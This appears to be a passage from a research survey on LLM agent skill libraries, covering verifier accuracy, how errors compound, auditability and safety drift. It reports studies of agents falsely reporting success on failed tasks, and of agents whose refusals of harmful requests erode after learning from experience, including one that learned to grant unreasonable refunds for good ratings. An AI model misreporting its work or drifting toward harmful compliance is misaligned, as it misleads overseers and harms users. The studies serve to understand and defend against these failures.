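The agent's reports on its own work were even less reliable in AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated personal apps. It reported success in 75.8% of the 1,879 failed attempts for which it recorded a verdict. The test used older models such as GPT-4o.

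Asking another model to read the record didn't help much. Advani scored judges by how often they rated a false success as more suspicious than a real one, where guessing would give 50%. No judge exceeded 65% on the customer-service tasks, even when given the full requirements. The judges tended to treat a confident closing message as evidence of success, but agents write such messages whether or not they have succeeded.

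#### Model judges on computer tasks

Judges do better when they can see more than the conversation, but their errors are still common. *VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared verifiers on phone tasks in AndroidWorld, desktop tasks in OSWorld and scientific software tasks in ScienceBoard, using each benchmark's official test as the correct answer. An ordinary model judge accepted 15% to 28% of failures as successes. Scripts that a model wrote to inspect each task's result did about as badly, accepting 17% to 26%, because some looked in the wrong place.

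VeriCUA, their own system, first explores the program to learn where it keeps its data. It then lists requirements and looks for evidence that each was met, including in saved files and databases. An agent's statement that it has finished never counts as evidence by itself. If the evidence is inconclusive, VeriCUA abstains, as it did on 18% to 30% of attempts. For a skill library, abstaining means not storing the procedure.

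How many bad procedures get through also depends on how often the agent succeeds. Let *p* be the share of attempts that really succeed, *r* the share of those that the verifier accepts, and *f* its false acceptance rate. The share of accepted attempts that actually failed is

*f*(1 − *p*) / [*f*(1 − *p*) + *rp*].

The table gives this share for the ordinary judge and for VeriCUA, using the figures that Sun and colleagues report.

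| Benchmark | Judge's false acceptance rate | Failures among runs the judge accepted | VeriCUA's false acceptance rate | Failures among runs VeriCUA accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld | 15.4% | 21% | 7.7% | 9% |
| OSWorld | 27.9% | 32% | 13.9% | 20% |
| ScienceBoard | 24.8% | 57% | 5.4% | about 23% |

The judge had similar false acceptance rates on OSWorld and ScienceBoard, yet more than half of the ScienceBoard runs it accepted were failures. The agent succeeded at only about a quarter of the ScienceBoard tasks, so there were many more failures for the judge to wrongly accept. This is a problem for skill libraries because an agent has the most to gain from learning tasks it often fails, and a judge's approval is least reliable on those tasks.

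*The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) compares judges' verdicts with human verdicts on two sets of web tasks. Each cell below gives the false acceptance rate, then the false rejection rate.

| Verifier and model | First set (140 attempts) | Second set (106 attempts) |
|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager's judge, GPT-4o | 45%, 24% | 60%, 12% |
| WebVoyager's judge, GPT-5.2 | 10%, 44% | 28%, 18% |
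| WebJudge, o4-mini | 22%, 33% | 40%, 12% |
| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | 7%, 57% | 26%, 29% |
| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 1%, 32% | 8%, 31% |

With a newer model, the two older judges accepted fewer failures but also rejected more successes. The Universal Verifier, built by Rosset and colleagues, uses the same newer model but selects the most relevant screenshots for each requirement. It also checks for actions nobody asked for, such as adding a warranty to an order. Rosset and colleagues refined it on the first set, so its 8% false acceptance rate on the second is the better estimate. It still rejects about three in ten successful attempts, which is probably acceptable for a skill library.

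#### Deterministic tests and people

A well-written deterministic test usually does better than a model judge. In *OpenComputer* (2026), coded checks agreed with human verdicts on 113 of 120 computer tasks, while a model judge agreed on 95. Code can inspect saved data and earlier output that no longer fits on the screen. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) lists changes that don't appear on the screen, such as deleted database entries, among the reasons that judges miss real successes.

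When coded checks fail, it is often by rejecting good work, because a test's author can't foresee every acceptable way of doing a task. *Back to Basics* (2026) reports a human audit of web attempts on which the code and a model judge had disagreed. The human sided with the judge on 34 of the 36 attempts that only the judge had passed, and with the code on 19 of the 24 that only the code had passed. *AgentRewardBench* (2025), which has expert verdicts on more than 1,300 web attempts, also found that rule-based tests reject many valid ones.

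Human judgements of success are also imperfect. After annotators had given their verdicts, Rosset and colleagues showed them the Universal Verifier's reasoning, and the annotators changed 16.6% of their judgements about outcomes. Nearly all the changes were from success to failure, because the verifier had detected something the annotators had missed. Reasonable people can also disagree about what counts as success. If a user asks for a table through one booking site and the agent books the same table through another, only some users would be satisfied.

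### What checks real work

Some jobs include a way to check the work. Programmers run tests after changing code, and accountants compare their books with an independent record such as a bank statement. In customer service, the check may be a complaint, which arrives days later and only if the customer notices the problem. A summary of the week's market news may have no check.

Suppose an agent writes a program that produces a monthly sales report. The company sold €2 million of goods in Europe and reports its results in dollars. Its policy is to convert sales at the month's average rate, $1.08 per euro, but the program fetches the rate on the day it runs, $1.11. The report shows $2.22 million instead of $2.16 million. The program runs without an error, the columns add up, and the chart looks normal.

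Most of the checks described so far would pass this report. The agent's statement that it had finished would be true, and a model judge would receive a complete report with plausible figures. Tests with invented data might also miss the error. *SKILLFOUNDRY* (2026), a system that builds libraries of scientific skills, sometimes tests a skill on such data to confirm that it accepts the right inputs and gives stable outputs. If the test data used one fixed exchange rate, the faulty program would pass, because the average rate and the day's rate would be the same.

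A deterministic test could easily catch the error by comparing the rate in the report with the finance department's official rate for the month, but someone has to know that the choice of rate matters before they can write that test. An accountant might notice the error, or a reconciliation against accounts that use the right rate might reveal it, unless the difference is small enough to look like a timing difference. Unlike "craft an iron pickaxe," the instruction "prepare the monthly sales report" doesn't include everything needed to check the result, because the important requirement is in a policy document.

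An attempt can also reach the right result in the wrong way. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) re-examined customer-service attempts that had left the database in the correct state and counted them as successes only if the agent had also followed the proper procedure. This lowered GPT-5's success rate on retail tasks from 79% to 58%. Similarly, if the average rate happened to match the day's rate in the month when someone tested the sales program, its first report would be correct even though the stored procedure was wrong.

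### Having a fresh agent reproduce the success

ASPIRE admits skills under a stricter rule than Voyager's single approval. After an agent repairs a robot program, it reports what went wrong, what fixed it, and which part of the fix might be useful elsewhere. A fresh agent then receives the proposed skill and independently attempts the original task from several starting positions. It marks each part of the proposal as sound, defective or untested. A coordinating agent admits only reusable entries whose success the fresh agent has reproduced, and checks that they use only permitted functions.

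This filters out skills that worked by luck and instructions that make sense only to the agent that wrote them. Suppose a verifier falsely accepts a particular bad skill 28% of the time, and its errors are independent between attempts. It would then approve that skill twice in a row about 8% of the time (0.28 × 0.28).

But errors are often not independent. A fresh agent that follows the faulty sales procedure will fetch the same wrong rate and produce the same $2.22 million, so its agreement is no evidence that the total is right. Having the agent write the report without seeing the stored procedure, then comparing the totals, would be more useful. Even this would catch the error only if the second agent finds the policy on exchange rates or happens to choose a different rate. Similarly, Sun and colleagues found that on phone tasks, adding a pass that looked at images improved VeriCUA's verdicts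 more than adding another pass of the same kind did.

ASPIRE also gets a reliable verdict on each attempt, because the simulator can easily report whether the robot succeeded. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that physical robots don't have this advantage. When the system learned to solve a Rubik's Cube with a real robot, a person had to scramble the cube and reset the scene between episodes. Lu and colleagues also note that ASPIRE checks a skill only once, on the task that produced it, and warn that some entries may become outdated or misleading. Li describes systems that can hold a new skill in quarantine, promote it after further evidence, and later demote it or restore an earlier version. A company could keep a new skill in quarantine until the month-end reconciliation.

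Reproducing a success also doesn't show that the skill was necessary, since the fresh agent might have succeeded without it. *Certifying That an Agent Skill Helps* (2026) proposes an exam that measures how much a skill raises an agent's success rate and stops once the evidence is strong enough. Stopping then tends to overestimate the benefit, because skills are more likely to pass during a lucky streak. In one experiment, skills that truly raised the success rate by five percentage points appeared to raise it by about eight when they passed. The first live pilot, with Claude Haiku 5.5 on six SkillsBench tasks, admitted no skills. Six tasks are too few to show whether the exam is too strict or the skills weren't useful, but the pilot suggests that proving a skill helps takes far more evidence than seeing it work once.

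### Whether software is the exception

One reply is that this comparison focuses on the hardest cases. Much of deployed agents' work is programming, which already provides the kind of interface and success check that Mineflayer and the critic gave Voyager. Commands have names and return text, error messages often identify the faulty line, and a project usually comes with tests. In their survey of agents that program robots, Li and colleagues contrast cheap, repeatable software tests with the physical world, where someone has to build a way to judge success and pay for every trial. If the Minecraft results depend on a clean interface and a reliable check, they should carry over to software first.

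This is largely right about verification. An agent that fixes a bug can run the tests, save the procedure and rerun the tests after the next update, while most customer emails have no comparable check. But tests cover only what the people who wrote them thought of. The sales program, which is also software, would pass every test in a project that had none for exchange rates.

The reply is weaker on how much a library will help. In SkillsBench, curated skills helped much less in software engineering than in natural science. Good tests make it easier to keep a library reliable, but a model needs the library less if it learned most of the procedures in training. Libraries may be most promising for software work that models know poorly but can still test, such as work with a company's own build tools or an unusual internal programming language.

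Companies can also make other work more like software. They can give an agent a function that looks up a customer's balance instead of making it read the balance from a screen, or write code that checks the exchange rate in every report against the official one. This takes effort for each system and each kind of task, so it makes most sense for work that the agent will repeat many times.

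## How errors compound in a growing library

Even a good verifier lets some flawed procedures into a library, and an agent may keep using them for months. When an agent writes the program that converts a month's European sales at the wrong exchange rate, for example, one early misunderstanding can spoil every later step of the task. If the harness stores the program, the error recurs every month. If the agent later copies the program's method into a quarterly forecast, that new skill will still contain the error even if someone deletes the original.

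Slips within a task, reuse of a flawed entry, and inheritance of its flaw by new entries need different remedies. The harness normally clears an agent's working history when a task ends, so a slip does no further damage unless something from that task enters the library. Deleting a flawed entry stops its direct reuse, but entries derived from it can still contain the flaw.

### Slips within one long task

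In the simplest model of a long task, the agent gets each step right with probability *p*, the steps are independent and any mistake is fatal. It then completes *n* steps with probability *p*ⁿ, which falls to one half when

*n* = ln(0.5) / ln(*p*).

An agent that is 99% reliable at each step reaches that point after 69 steps, and one that is 99.9% reliable after 693.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested whether mistakes are independent. The researchers gave models a list of words, each with a number, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. The best model in their first test, Qwen3-32B, was almost perfect on the first turn, but by the fifteenth it had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on. To find out why, the researchers planted wrong totals among a model's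 earlier answers. The more errors the model saw there, the more new ones it made. Larger models had the same problem, but models that reason before answering did not.

In real work, an agent can also notice a mistake and correct it. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, looked for such corrections in 95 failed runs of systems that combine several agents. The error that led to the failure typically appeared about a fifth of the way through. In 68 runs, something in the record, such as a search result, contradicted the error before the run ended, but in 60 of those no agent acted on it. Agents that got stuck often changed their plans but kept the false belief that had caused the trouble. The sample contains only failures, though, so it leaves out every run that an agent rescued, and a language model annotated the runs.

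According to *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026), the usual result is output that is internally consistent but wrong, for example because an early database query left out a filter. A verifier that looks for contradictions could easily accept such output.

### An illustration of how a library fills with flaws

The following numbers are an illustration, not measurements. Suppose that a share *s* of an agent's attempts truly succeed, that the verifier accepts good attempts at rate *t* and bad ones at rate *f*, and that each accepted attempt becomes one entry. The flawed share of the library is

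(1 − *s*)*f* / [*st* + (1 − *s*)*f*].

This is the same calculation that gave the share of failures among the computer tasks a judge accepted. In the table, *t* is 95%. The last column gives the chance that a new skill inherits no flaws if it calls five independent entries.

| Attempts that succeed (*s*) | Bad attempts accepted (*f*) | Flawed share of library | All five entries sound |
|---|---|---|---|
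| 60% | 20% | 12% | 52% |
| 60% | 2% | 1.4% | 93% |
| 20% | 20% | 46% | 5% |
| 20% | 2% | 8% | 67% |

A model acting as judge commonly has a false acceptance rate of 20%. With that verifier, 12% of the skills in the library are flawed when the agent mostly succeeds at its tasks, and 46% are flawed when it mostly fails. A bad task order can lower the agent's success rate this much by giving it hard tasks before it has learned the easier ones. A weak verifier and a bad task order are therefore much worse together than either is alone.

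The model can also show how skills inherit flaws from the skills they call. Suppose the agent writes a second layer of skills, each calling five from the first. An attempt succeeds only if all five are sound and the agent gets the rest right, which it does 60% of the time. With the weak verifier, the share of flawed skills rises from 12% in the first layer to 32% in the second and 68% in a third layer built the same way. With the strong verifier, it rises from 1.4% to 1.6% and then 1.7%. The increase is small because the strong verifier catches nearly all the additional failures that flawed skills cause.

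Real entries are not independent, because one model writes them all and one verifier checks them, so they tend to share mistakes. An agent that misunderstands the exchange-rate policy will probably get it wrong in every report program it writes. Shared mistakes raise the chance that five entries are all sound, but also the chance that all five are faulty. In the extreme case, where the five are either all sound or all faulty, those chances are 88% and 12%.

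The model's error estimate is too high when a flawed part doesn't spoil the skill that calls it. The estimate can also be too low, because the model counts every entry from a successful attempt as sound. An entry that worked once may be too specific for the next task, and two sound entries can give conflicting advice.

### What happens when agents reuse flawed entries

In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) varied only the agent's verifier. They tested three agents built on GPT-4o-mini: one answered questions about hospital records, one planned a car's path, and one classified attacks on a network. Each started with 100 to 180 stored examples and consulted the most similar ones on every new task. The table shows the success rate under four rules for adding new examples.

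| What the agent adds to its memory | Hospital records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Every attempt | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Attempts that a model approves | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Attempts that agree with the known answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

Two of the agents did worse when they stored everything than when they learned nothing. The driving agent did worse even when a model screened its entries.

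The more a new task resembled a stored one, the more closely the agents tended to copy the stored output. To isolate the effect of errors, Xiong and colleagues ran a second driving agent that retrieved the same examples with the correct paths filled in. The ordinary agent fell further and further behind this one when it stored everything or relied on the model's approval, but the gap closed when it used the strict rule. The effect may be weaker for systems such as ReasoningBank that store general lessons, which are harder to copy than the complete past attempts stored here.

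An entry can also become outdated after the verifier has correctly approved it. *Experience Rot* (2026) describes tasks that agents could complete only 3% to 10% of the time without stored experience. Valid experience made the tasks possible, but agents lost much of that gain when the experience was out of date, whether they had stored it as notes or as Python scripts. The more an agent had used a tool, the more it relied on its experience of that tool, so the most heavily used entries may be the hardest to give up when the tool changes.

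### Whether new entries inherit old flaws

Evidence about inheritance is harder to get because researchers have to trace where an entry came from. In *When Self-Evolution Backfires*, Shang, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran an agent through the same 50 command-line tasks in each of five rounds. After each round, a model that could see the existing library wrote new skills, and all of them went into later prompts. The agent passed 48% of tasks in the first round, 62% in the third (with 105 skills) and 50% in the fifth (with 179).

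Shang and colleagues then deleted the eight skills they had identified as harmful, but this recovered only 1.7 of the 12.3 points lost since the third round. Deleting those eight and their descendants recovered 6.7. In one case, a faulty skill for resolving conflicts in Git, a tool that tracks changes to code, had led to two more skills for related operations. Both remained after the first was deleted, and the agent kept failing four of seven Git tasks.

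The paper's conclusion that contamination is irreversible goes further than the evidence. The fall from 62% to 50% is six tasks out of 50, and the margins of error overlap. The paper also counts a skill as a descendant if the model wrote it with the harmful one in view. That could cover a large part of the library, so some of the recovery may come from a shorter prompt. On a separate set of 200 shell tasks, the supposedly contaminated library still outperformed three basic hand-written skills, with a pass rate of 65.5% compared with 57.5%.

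The evidence for the remedy is more persuasive than the evidence for the diagnosis. Before a skill reaches the agent, a gate checks its format, has a model review its content, and compares results on 14 separate tasks with and without the skill. A second step admits only skills that improve the results of the whole set. With both steps, the agent's pass rate rose in every round and reached 72% with 37 skills. It reached 62% without the trial on separate tasks and 64% without the second step. In the latter case each skill had passed its own checks, which suggests that individually harmless skills do interfere with each other. Voyager's critic checked only whether a program had completed the task it was written for. A company that wanted a gate like this would need test tasks with reliable answers.

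A flawed rule can also return after someone deletes it. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) point out in *More Memory, Worse Agents* that an agent following a bad rule leaves a record of bad actions. A model that later draws lessons from that record may write the same rule again. Their system keeps the records, but writes new advice for each task and then discards it. In four comparisons, discarding the advice beat storing it by between 3.3 and 28 percentage points.

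That is good evidence that stored lessons can do harm, but it doesn't show that the harm came from rules reappearing. In most of the settings tested, lessons were more likely to look harmful if their "parents" did, but difficult tasks could make both look harmful. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that similar failures in several descendants don't establish that the failures were inherited.

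In another experiment on stored rules, an agent succeeded on 40% of 30 AppWorld tasks with correct skills, 23% with no skills and 20% with skills that contained a wrong rule. The direct harm from the wrong rules was roughly one fewer task completed than with no skills. Most of the gap between correct and faulty skills came from losing the help that correct skills gave.

### Unsafe habits from ordinary work

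So far, "flawed" has meant that a procedure doesn't do its job, but an agent can also learn from experience to do things it should refuse. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested this with several kinds of memory and with tools that agents made for themselves.

In the first memory test, a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B worked through ordinary programming problems for three rounds and summarised its strategies. Shao and colleagues then put those strategies in its prompt and asked it to write harmful software. The share of these requests it refused fell from 99.4% before the practice to 54.4% afterwards, and the share it carried out rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

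The second test used 40 short histories in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, in which a questionable shortcut had earned good ratings. In one medical case, the agent had learned that reassurance pleased patients, and it advised a person with a gunshot wound to breathe deeply. Across seven models, agents with these histories acted against the interests of the user or the company 71.8% of the time on average. Without the histories, they never did. Because the researchers designed the histories to tempt the agent, the figure measures how readily agents follow a bad pattern and is weak evidence of how often one would arise.

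In a third test, the pattern arose by itself. Shao and colleagues ran a customer-service agent through 100 rounds of simulated requests and gave it ten test requests every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable through round 50, so an inspection then would have found nothing wrong, but at round 60 it was suddenly much less safe. Between those checks, according to the logs, it had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating and begun to associate refunds with good ratings. The timing means little, because this was one scenario with ten test requests, and memory makes even identical agents diverge from run to run.

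#### Tools that agents make for themselves

The tool experiment used 25 pairs of tasks. The first task in a pair was harmless, such as extracting the files from an archive, and gave the agent a reason to build a tool. The second was similar but contained a trap, such as an archive with a file whose name would place it outside the chosen folder, where it could overwrite a system file. Agents handled the second task unsafely in 65.5% of cases, averaged over eight models.

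Shao and colleagues divide the unsafe cases by cause. In 34.5% of all cases, the stored tool was vulnerable. In another 31%, the tool was sound, but the agent used it without a check that the new situation required. Inspecting every tool perfectly before storage would therefore not have prevented almost half of the unsafe outcomes. The main results include no comparison with agents that faced the second task without a stored tool, so we can't tell how much of the problem came from reuse. *Practice Makes Unsafe* (2026) studies a related failure called skill misevolution, in which an unsafe saved skill later causes harm on a harmless request.

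#### Experience from harmless tasks alone

In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether harmless experience alone can have this effect. They let agents with Agent Workflow Memory or ReasoningBank learn only from harmless web and household tasks, then gave them harmful instructions. All seven models complied more often after learning. With Agent Workflow Memory, GPT-4o's compliance with one set of harmful web requests rose from 37% to 50%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 17% to 23%.

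Zhao and colleagues tested whether a longer prompt alone weakens a model's caution by replacing the retrieved experience with extra instructions of the same length. GPT-4o had gone from 37% to 51% with ReasoningBank's experience but reached only 38% with the extra instructions, so the content of the experience caused most of the change. In another test with GPT-4o, retrieving more entries at a time made the agent less safe, though each entry was harmless.

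Zhao and colleagues attribute the loss of safety to the experience, which contains ways to complete tasks and no examples of declining them. They read the cases where an agent had become unsafe, and most fit this explanation. In 18% to 39% of the household cases, however, the experience had mainly corrected the format of the agent's output. Those agents had apparently failed at the harmful task before, so part of the measured loss of safety is a gain in competence.

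The contamination formula doesn't cover this kind of harm, because every entry came from a harmless task and even a verifier that never misjudged success would have let them all in. Adding experience of refusing harmful requests made the agents safer, but also made them refuse harmless ones. When Shao and colleagues told agents that memories were "for reference only", the coding agent's refusal rate for harmful requests recovered from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below 99.4%.

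### Stating when a skill does not apply

A sound skill can mislead an agent that uses it on the wrong task. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Not to Imitate*, measured this in situations where the closest stored skill called for the wrong tool. Just before a model names a tool, it assigns a score to each possible next piece of text. Their measure is

margin = (highest score for a wrong tool) − (highest score for the right tool or for using none),

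so a positive number means that the model is leaning towards a mistake. The margin was 7.31 with no stored skills and 10.71 with two skills taken from past successes. The relevant-looking examples had made the model more confident in the wrong choice.

Their remedy is to store limits along with each procedure. Each entry lists the usual goal, steps and tools, plus when the procedure applies, warning signs, what to avoid and how to recover from a failure. An entry for the sales report might be limited to reports that use the day's exchange rate, and list a request for monthly figures as a warning sign. These additions reduced the margin to 2.26, a large improvement, though the model still favoured the wrong tool on average. Filling the same space with neutral text or more procedure lowered the margin only to between 5 and 7.

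The table gives success rates in AppWorld.

| Model | No skills | Ordinary skills | Skills with conditions for use | Full entries and repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 29.8% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 36.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 33.3% | 46.4% | 53.6% | 57.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 62.5% | 66.1% | 60.1% | 76.2% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 35.1% | 53.0% | 53.0% | 54.8% |

The paper's headline gain of 23.8 points is for Qwen3-14B using the full system, measured against using no skills. The full system's advantage over ordinary skills ranges from 1.8 to 10.7 points and is smallest for the largest model. Adding only a statement of when a skill applies gave mixed results.

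Part of the gain comes from a repair step that runs after an error. When Lin and colleagues removed it from the smallest model's agent but kept the stored limits, success fell to 29.2%, slightly below the agent with no skills. With the repair step but not the limits, success was even lower, at 25.6%, so the agent needed both. They also switched off the models' extended reasoning, which might have caught some of the bad matches.

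Recording a skill's limits requires knowing where it fails, and an agent that has used the skill only where it works has no evidence of that. Lin and colleagues extract these limits partly from failed attempts. ReasoningBank keeps such attempts, but Agent Workflow Memory discards them.

### Why errors looked harmless in Minecraft

None of this was prominent in the Voyager results, although its critic made mistakes. That is probably mainly because a broken Minecraft program fails visibly the next time the agent calls it. Suppose the critic wrongly approves a version of `craftWoodenPickaxe` that never places the crafting table. When `mineCobblestone` calls it, no pickaxe appears, the game reports what is missing, and the character gets no stone. The critic rejects the attempt, and the model can add the missing step in its next draft.

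*ASIWorld* (2026) reports a similar contrast from a survival game. Most of the agents tested eventually recovered from explicit errors, though often after a lot of trial and error. They had much more trouble with preparations and final steps that no error message prompted. The faulty sales program is a problem of the second kind, since it runs every month without an error message.

Voyager's failures were visible and did little harm. A broken program used up a few prompting rounds, and nothing Voyager did later could lower its count of items. A score for an office agent would have to fall each time a wrong report reached a manager. The experiment was also short, with at most 160 tasks in a run, so a library had little time to develop the third layer, where the illustration becomes alarming.

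*SoK* (2026), a survey of agent skills, reports that Voyager succeeded but that self-written skills do poorly in open-ended settings. It attributes Voyager's success to a constrained world with deterministic checks, though Voyager's critic was itself a model.

Some errors may still have compounded. Wang and colleagues never measured how many of Voyager's stored programs were faulty. Shi and colleagues' later Minecraft agent never made diamond tools when they removed the step that repairs stored programs. Errors building up through layers of skills could explain that failure, but the researchers didn't count them.

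### Whether reuse repairs a library

The same feature of Minecraft suggests a reply to the whole argument. Every use of a skill also tests it, so faults should show up soonest in the skills an agent uses most. For example, a serious fault in the robot skill for gripping a bowl could have shown up in any of 66 later programs. On this view, a growing library could become more reliable with age, as widely used software often does.

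How soon reuse exposes a fault depends on how likely each use is to reveal it. If that probability is *d* and the uses are independent, the agent discovers the fault after 1/*d* uses on average. In Minecraft *d* is close to 1, so the first reuse usually reveals the fault. If an accountant has a one-in-ten chance of noticing the wrong exchange rate in any monthly report, finding the error takes ten months on average. By then the company has ten wrong reports, and the agent may have written other skills based on the faulty program.

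Xiong and colleagues tested a version of this reply. Their agents tracked how well tasks went when each stored example was used, and deleted examples with a poor record. When results were judged against known answers, deletion raised success from 38.9% to 42.7% on hospital records, from 50.9% to 51.8% in driving and from 63.3% to 67.7% on network attacks. When a model judged the results, success rose by less than a percentage point on hospital records, and fell from 37.0% to 34.0% in driving and from 60.7% to 53.1% on network attacks. Reuse exposed bad entries only when the verifier was accurate enough to identify bad results, and deletion based on the weak verifier also removed good examples.

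*SkillOps* (2026) reports a more favourable result with software that maintains a library between tasks by looking for problems, such as skills that no longer fit together. In ALFWorld, an agent with a maintained library succeeded 79.5% of the time, 8.8 percentage points more than the best alternative. The maintenance costs very little because it follows fixed rules and makes almost no calls to a language model. But in ALFWorld, as in Minecraft, the agent gets a clear signal of whether it has succeeded.

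Asking the agent to find its own mistakes is not a reliable substitute for such a signal. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long tasks, cites evidence that when models correct their reasoning without an outside check, they do not reliably improve it and sometimes make it worse.

Once someone finds a fault, the work needed to repair it depends on how it spread to other skills. Voyager's programs call one another by name, so correcting `craftWoodenPickaxe` also corrects every program that calls it. Written lessons aren't linked this way, so if a model has reworded a faulty lesson in three later ones, someone has to find and correct all three. Shang and colleagues note that existing libraries don't record which skills the agent could see when it wrote a new one.

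## Whether people can audit a growing library

Before anyone can correct a faulty skill, someone has to find it. Voyager's designers describe its skills as interpretable, and in one sense they plainly are. Anyone who knows JavaScript can open `mineCobblestone` and follow its steps. But auditing a whole library takes more than being able to read its programs. Four properties matter:

- A person can read one entry and understand what it does.
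- The library records where each entry came from and how it has changed.
- A person can test how an entry behaves.
- A person can foresee what entries will do in combination.

Readable entries can still combine in ways nobody foresees. Suppose an office agent has stored two programs. The first converts a month's European sales from euros to dollars at the average rate of $1.08 and saves the result over the original figures. The second converts European sales to dollars at the same rate and then prepares a forecast. Both are short, clearly written and correct when they start from euros. But if the agent runs the first and then the second on the same spreadsheet, €2 million becomes $2.16 million and then $2.33 million. Nobody would find this error by reading either program alone, and each would pass its own test.

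Minecraft has conflicts like this too. A smelting program might burn the planks that another program needs for a pickaxe. But the game would report the missing planks right away, whereas the forecast would just be 8% too high.

### How readable one entry is

Many published skills are hard to understand even one at a time. According to *What Keeps Agent Skills from Being Reusable?* (2026), a SKILL.md file must have a name and a description of up to 1,024 characters. The instructions that follow have no fixed structure, though the format's guidelines recommend fewer than 500 lines. A library of 500 skills could therefore contain nearly 250,000 lines even if every file followed that recommendation.

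*Toward User Comprehension Supports for LLM Agent Skill Specifications* (Wen, 2026) examined 878 cybersecurity skill files for four things that would help a reader know what to expect. It found that 92% named the inputs or tools the skill needs, 63% described its output, 51% mentioned its limits and 19% gave an example. Only 2.3% had all four.

Wen also tried to work out from the files alone how to test six skills that analyse network logs. One included sample output, which made a first test easy to set up. For the other five, he had to read the accompanying code to find details such as the command to run or the names of the output fields. Sample output alone doesn't show that a skill works, though, because the code may not reliably produce it.

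These percentages are rough. A program searched the files for telltale words and headings, and Wen did not check its results by hand or ask any users what they understood.

Hong and Imani (2026), in *From Anatomy to Smells*, collected advice on writing skills from 29 sources and found that over 99% of SKILL.md files break at least one guideline. With that many sources, almost any file would probably break something, so the figure isn't alarming by itself. They also found that later revisions rarely remove these flaws, which matters more for a growing library.

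Both studies cover published skills. An agent's own entries may be harder to follow, because nobody wrote them with an outside reader in mind.

### Code, written lessons and model weights

An agent can also learn through changes to its model's weights. The table compares the three ways of storing what it has learned.

| Property | Code | Written lessons | Changes to weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading one entry | Possible for a programmer | Possible for anyone who knows the work | Impossible, since there is no separate entry to read |
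| Recording origin and revisions | Easy, if the harness keeps a history | Easy, if the harness keeps a history | Developers can record the training data, but not easily which example caused which behaviour |
| Testing behaviour | Run the program | Watch what the agent does after reading the lesson | Watch what the retrained model does |
| Foreseeing combinations | Partly possible, by tracing which programs call each other | Difficult | Difficult |

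More people can read a written lesson than a program, but the agent's behavior is harder to predict from a lesson. Someone auditing the web agent's memory about straight-line driving times would have had to judge whether the advice was good and predict when the agent would apply it.

Weight changes are the hardest to audit. In Li's comparison, they are the only form that people can't inspect as text, so people can check them only by probing the model's behaviour. Developers can restore the earlier weights, but they can't easily remove one bad procedure without affecting the rest. With a library, they can delete just the bad entry, provided someone reviews the library and finds it.

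### Checking entries in combination

A library of *n* skills contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. Fifty skills make 1,225 pairs and 500 make 124,750, so a library that grows tenfold has about a hundred times as many pairs to check. At one minute per pair, a reviewer would need about 2,080 hours, or a full working year, to check every pair in the larger library, which also contains more than 20 million groups of three.

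Most of these combinations will never matter. If stored programs call one another by name, as Voyager's do, ordinary software can list which programs depend on which, and a reviewer can ignore many of the other pairs. But this list would miss the link between the two sales programs, because neither calls the other. They affect each other through a shared spreadsheet, and only if the agent runs both.

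*Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition* (2026) points out that two skills may be independent in one task and connected in another. For example, a skill that lists files is independent of a skill that writes reports until a task requires a report on those files. A reviewer therefore can't judge a pair of skills without knowing what tasks the agent will use them for.

Skills from strangers make a library harder to audit. In *When Safe Skills Collide*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) found that reviewing public skills one at a time can miss harm that is possible only when skills are combined. The 651 skills in their collection had each passed inspection, but together they formed 211,575 pairs.

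Companies maintain software with thousands of functions, and nobody checks every pair. Programmers decide in advance which functions run together, and they can test the assembled program before anyone uses it. An agent, however, puts together a new combination of skills for each task, so there is no finished program to test.

A company can still borrow part of the method by testing the library as a whole. Shang and colleagues did this by admitting only skills that improved the results of the entire set. Keeping the library small enough for people to manage also helps, and may suit the agent better. Li cites a study in which a single agent's performance dropped sharply once it had more than about 64 to 128 skills.

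### Cleaning up a library automatically

Programmers use "technical debt" to mean shortcuts and neglected repairs that make software harder to work with later. *SkillOps* applies the idea to skill libraries, using "skill technical debt" for defects that may not break any single skill but make the library's skills harder to find, combine or run. Examples include duplicates, outdated copies, missing files, skills with no check on their results, and skills whose output doesn't fit the next skill's input.

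The system first describes each skill as a contract with five parts: the conditions for using it, the operation, what it produces, a check on the product and the known ways it can fail. It then scores the skill on five measures:

- how often recent tasks used it successfully
- how many near-duplicates it has
- how well its output fits the skills that depend on it
- how often it fails
- whether it has a check on its results

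Depending on the scores, the system merges duplicates, repairs or retires failing skills, adds missing checks, or inserts a small converter between two skills that don't fit together.

Contracts like these could catch the double conversion if their labels included the currency. The mismatch would be obvious if the first program's output were labeled "sales in dollars" and the forecast required "sales in euros", but not if both labels were just "sales figures".

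The measured benefit of maintenance is modest. In ALFWorld, the household text game, the system's own agent succeeded 79.5% of the time with maintenance between tasks and 71.9% without it. When seven other agents received the cleaned library instead of the original, their success rates rose by 0 to 2.9 percentage points. The original library held 200 expert-written skills with no deliberately added defects, so there may have been little to repair.

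The *SkillOps* agent's lead over rival agents is also smaller than the headline figure of 8.8 points suggests. In a test on 185 tasks, it and the strongest rival both scored 79.5% when they had the same structured details about each task. When neither had those details, the *SkillOps* agent led by 77.3% to 70.8%.

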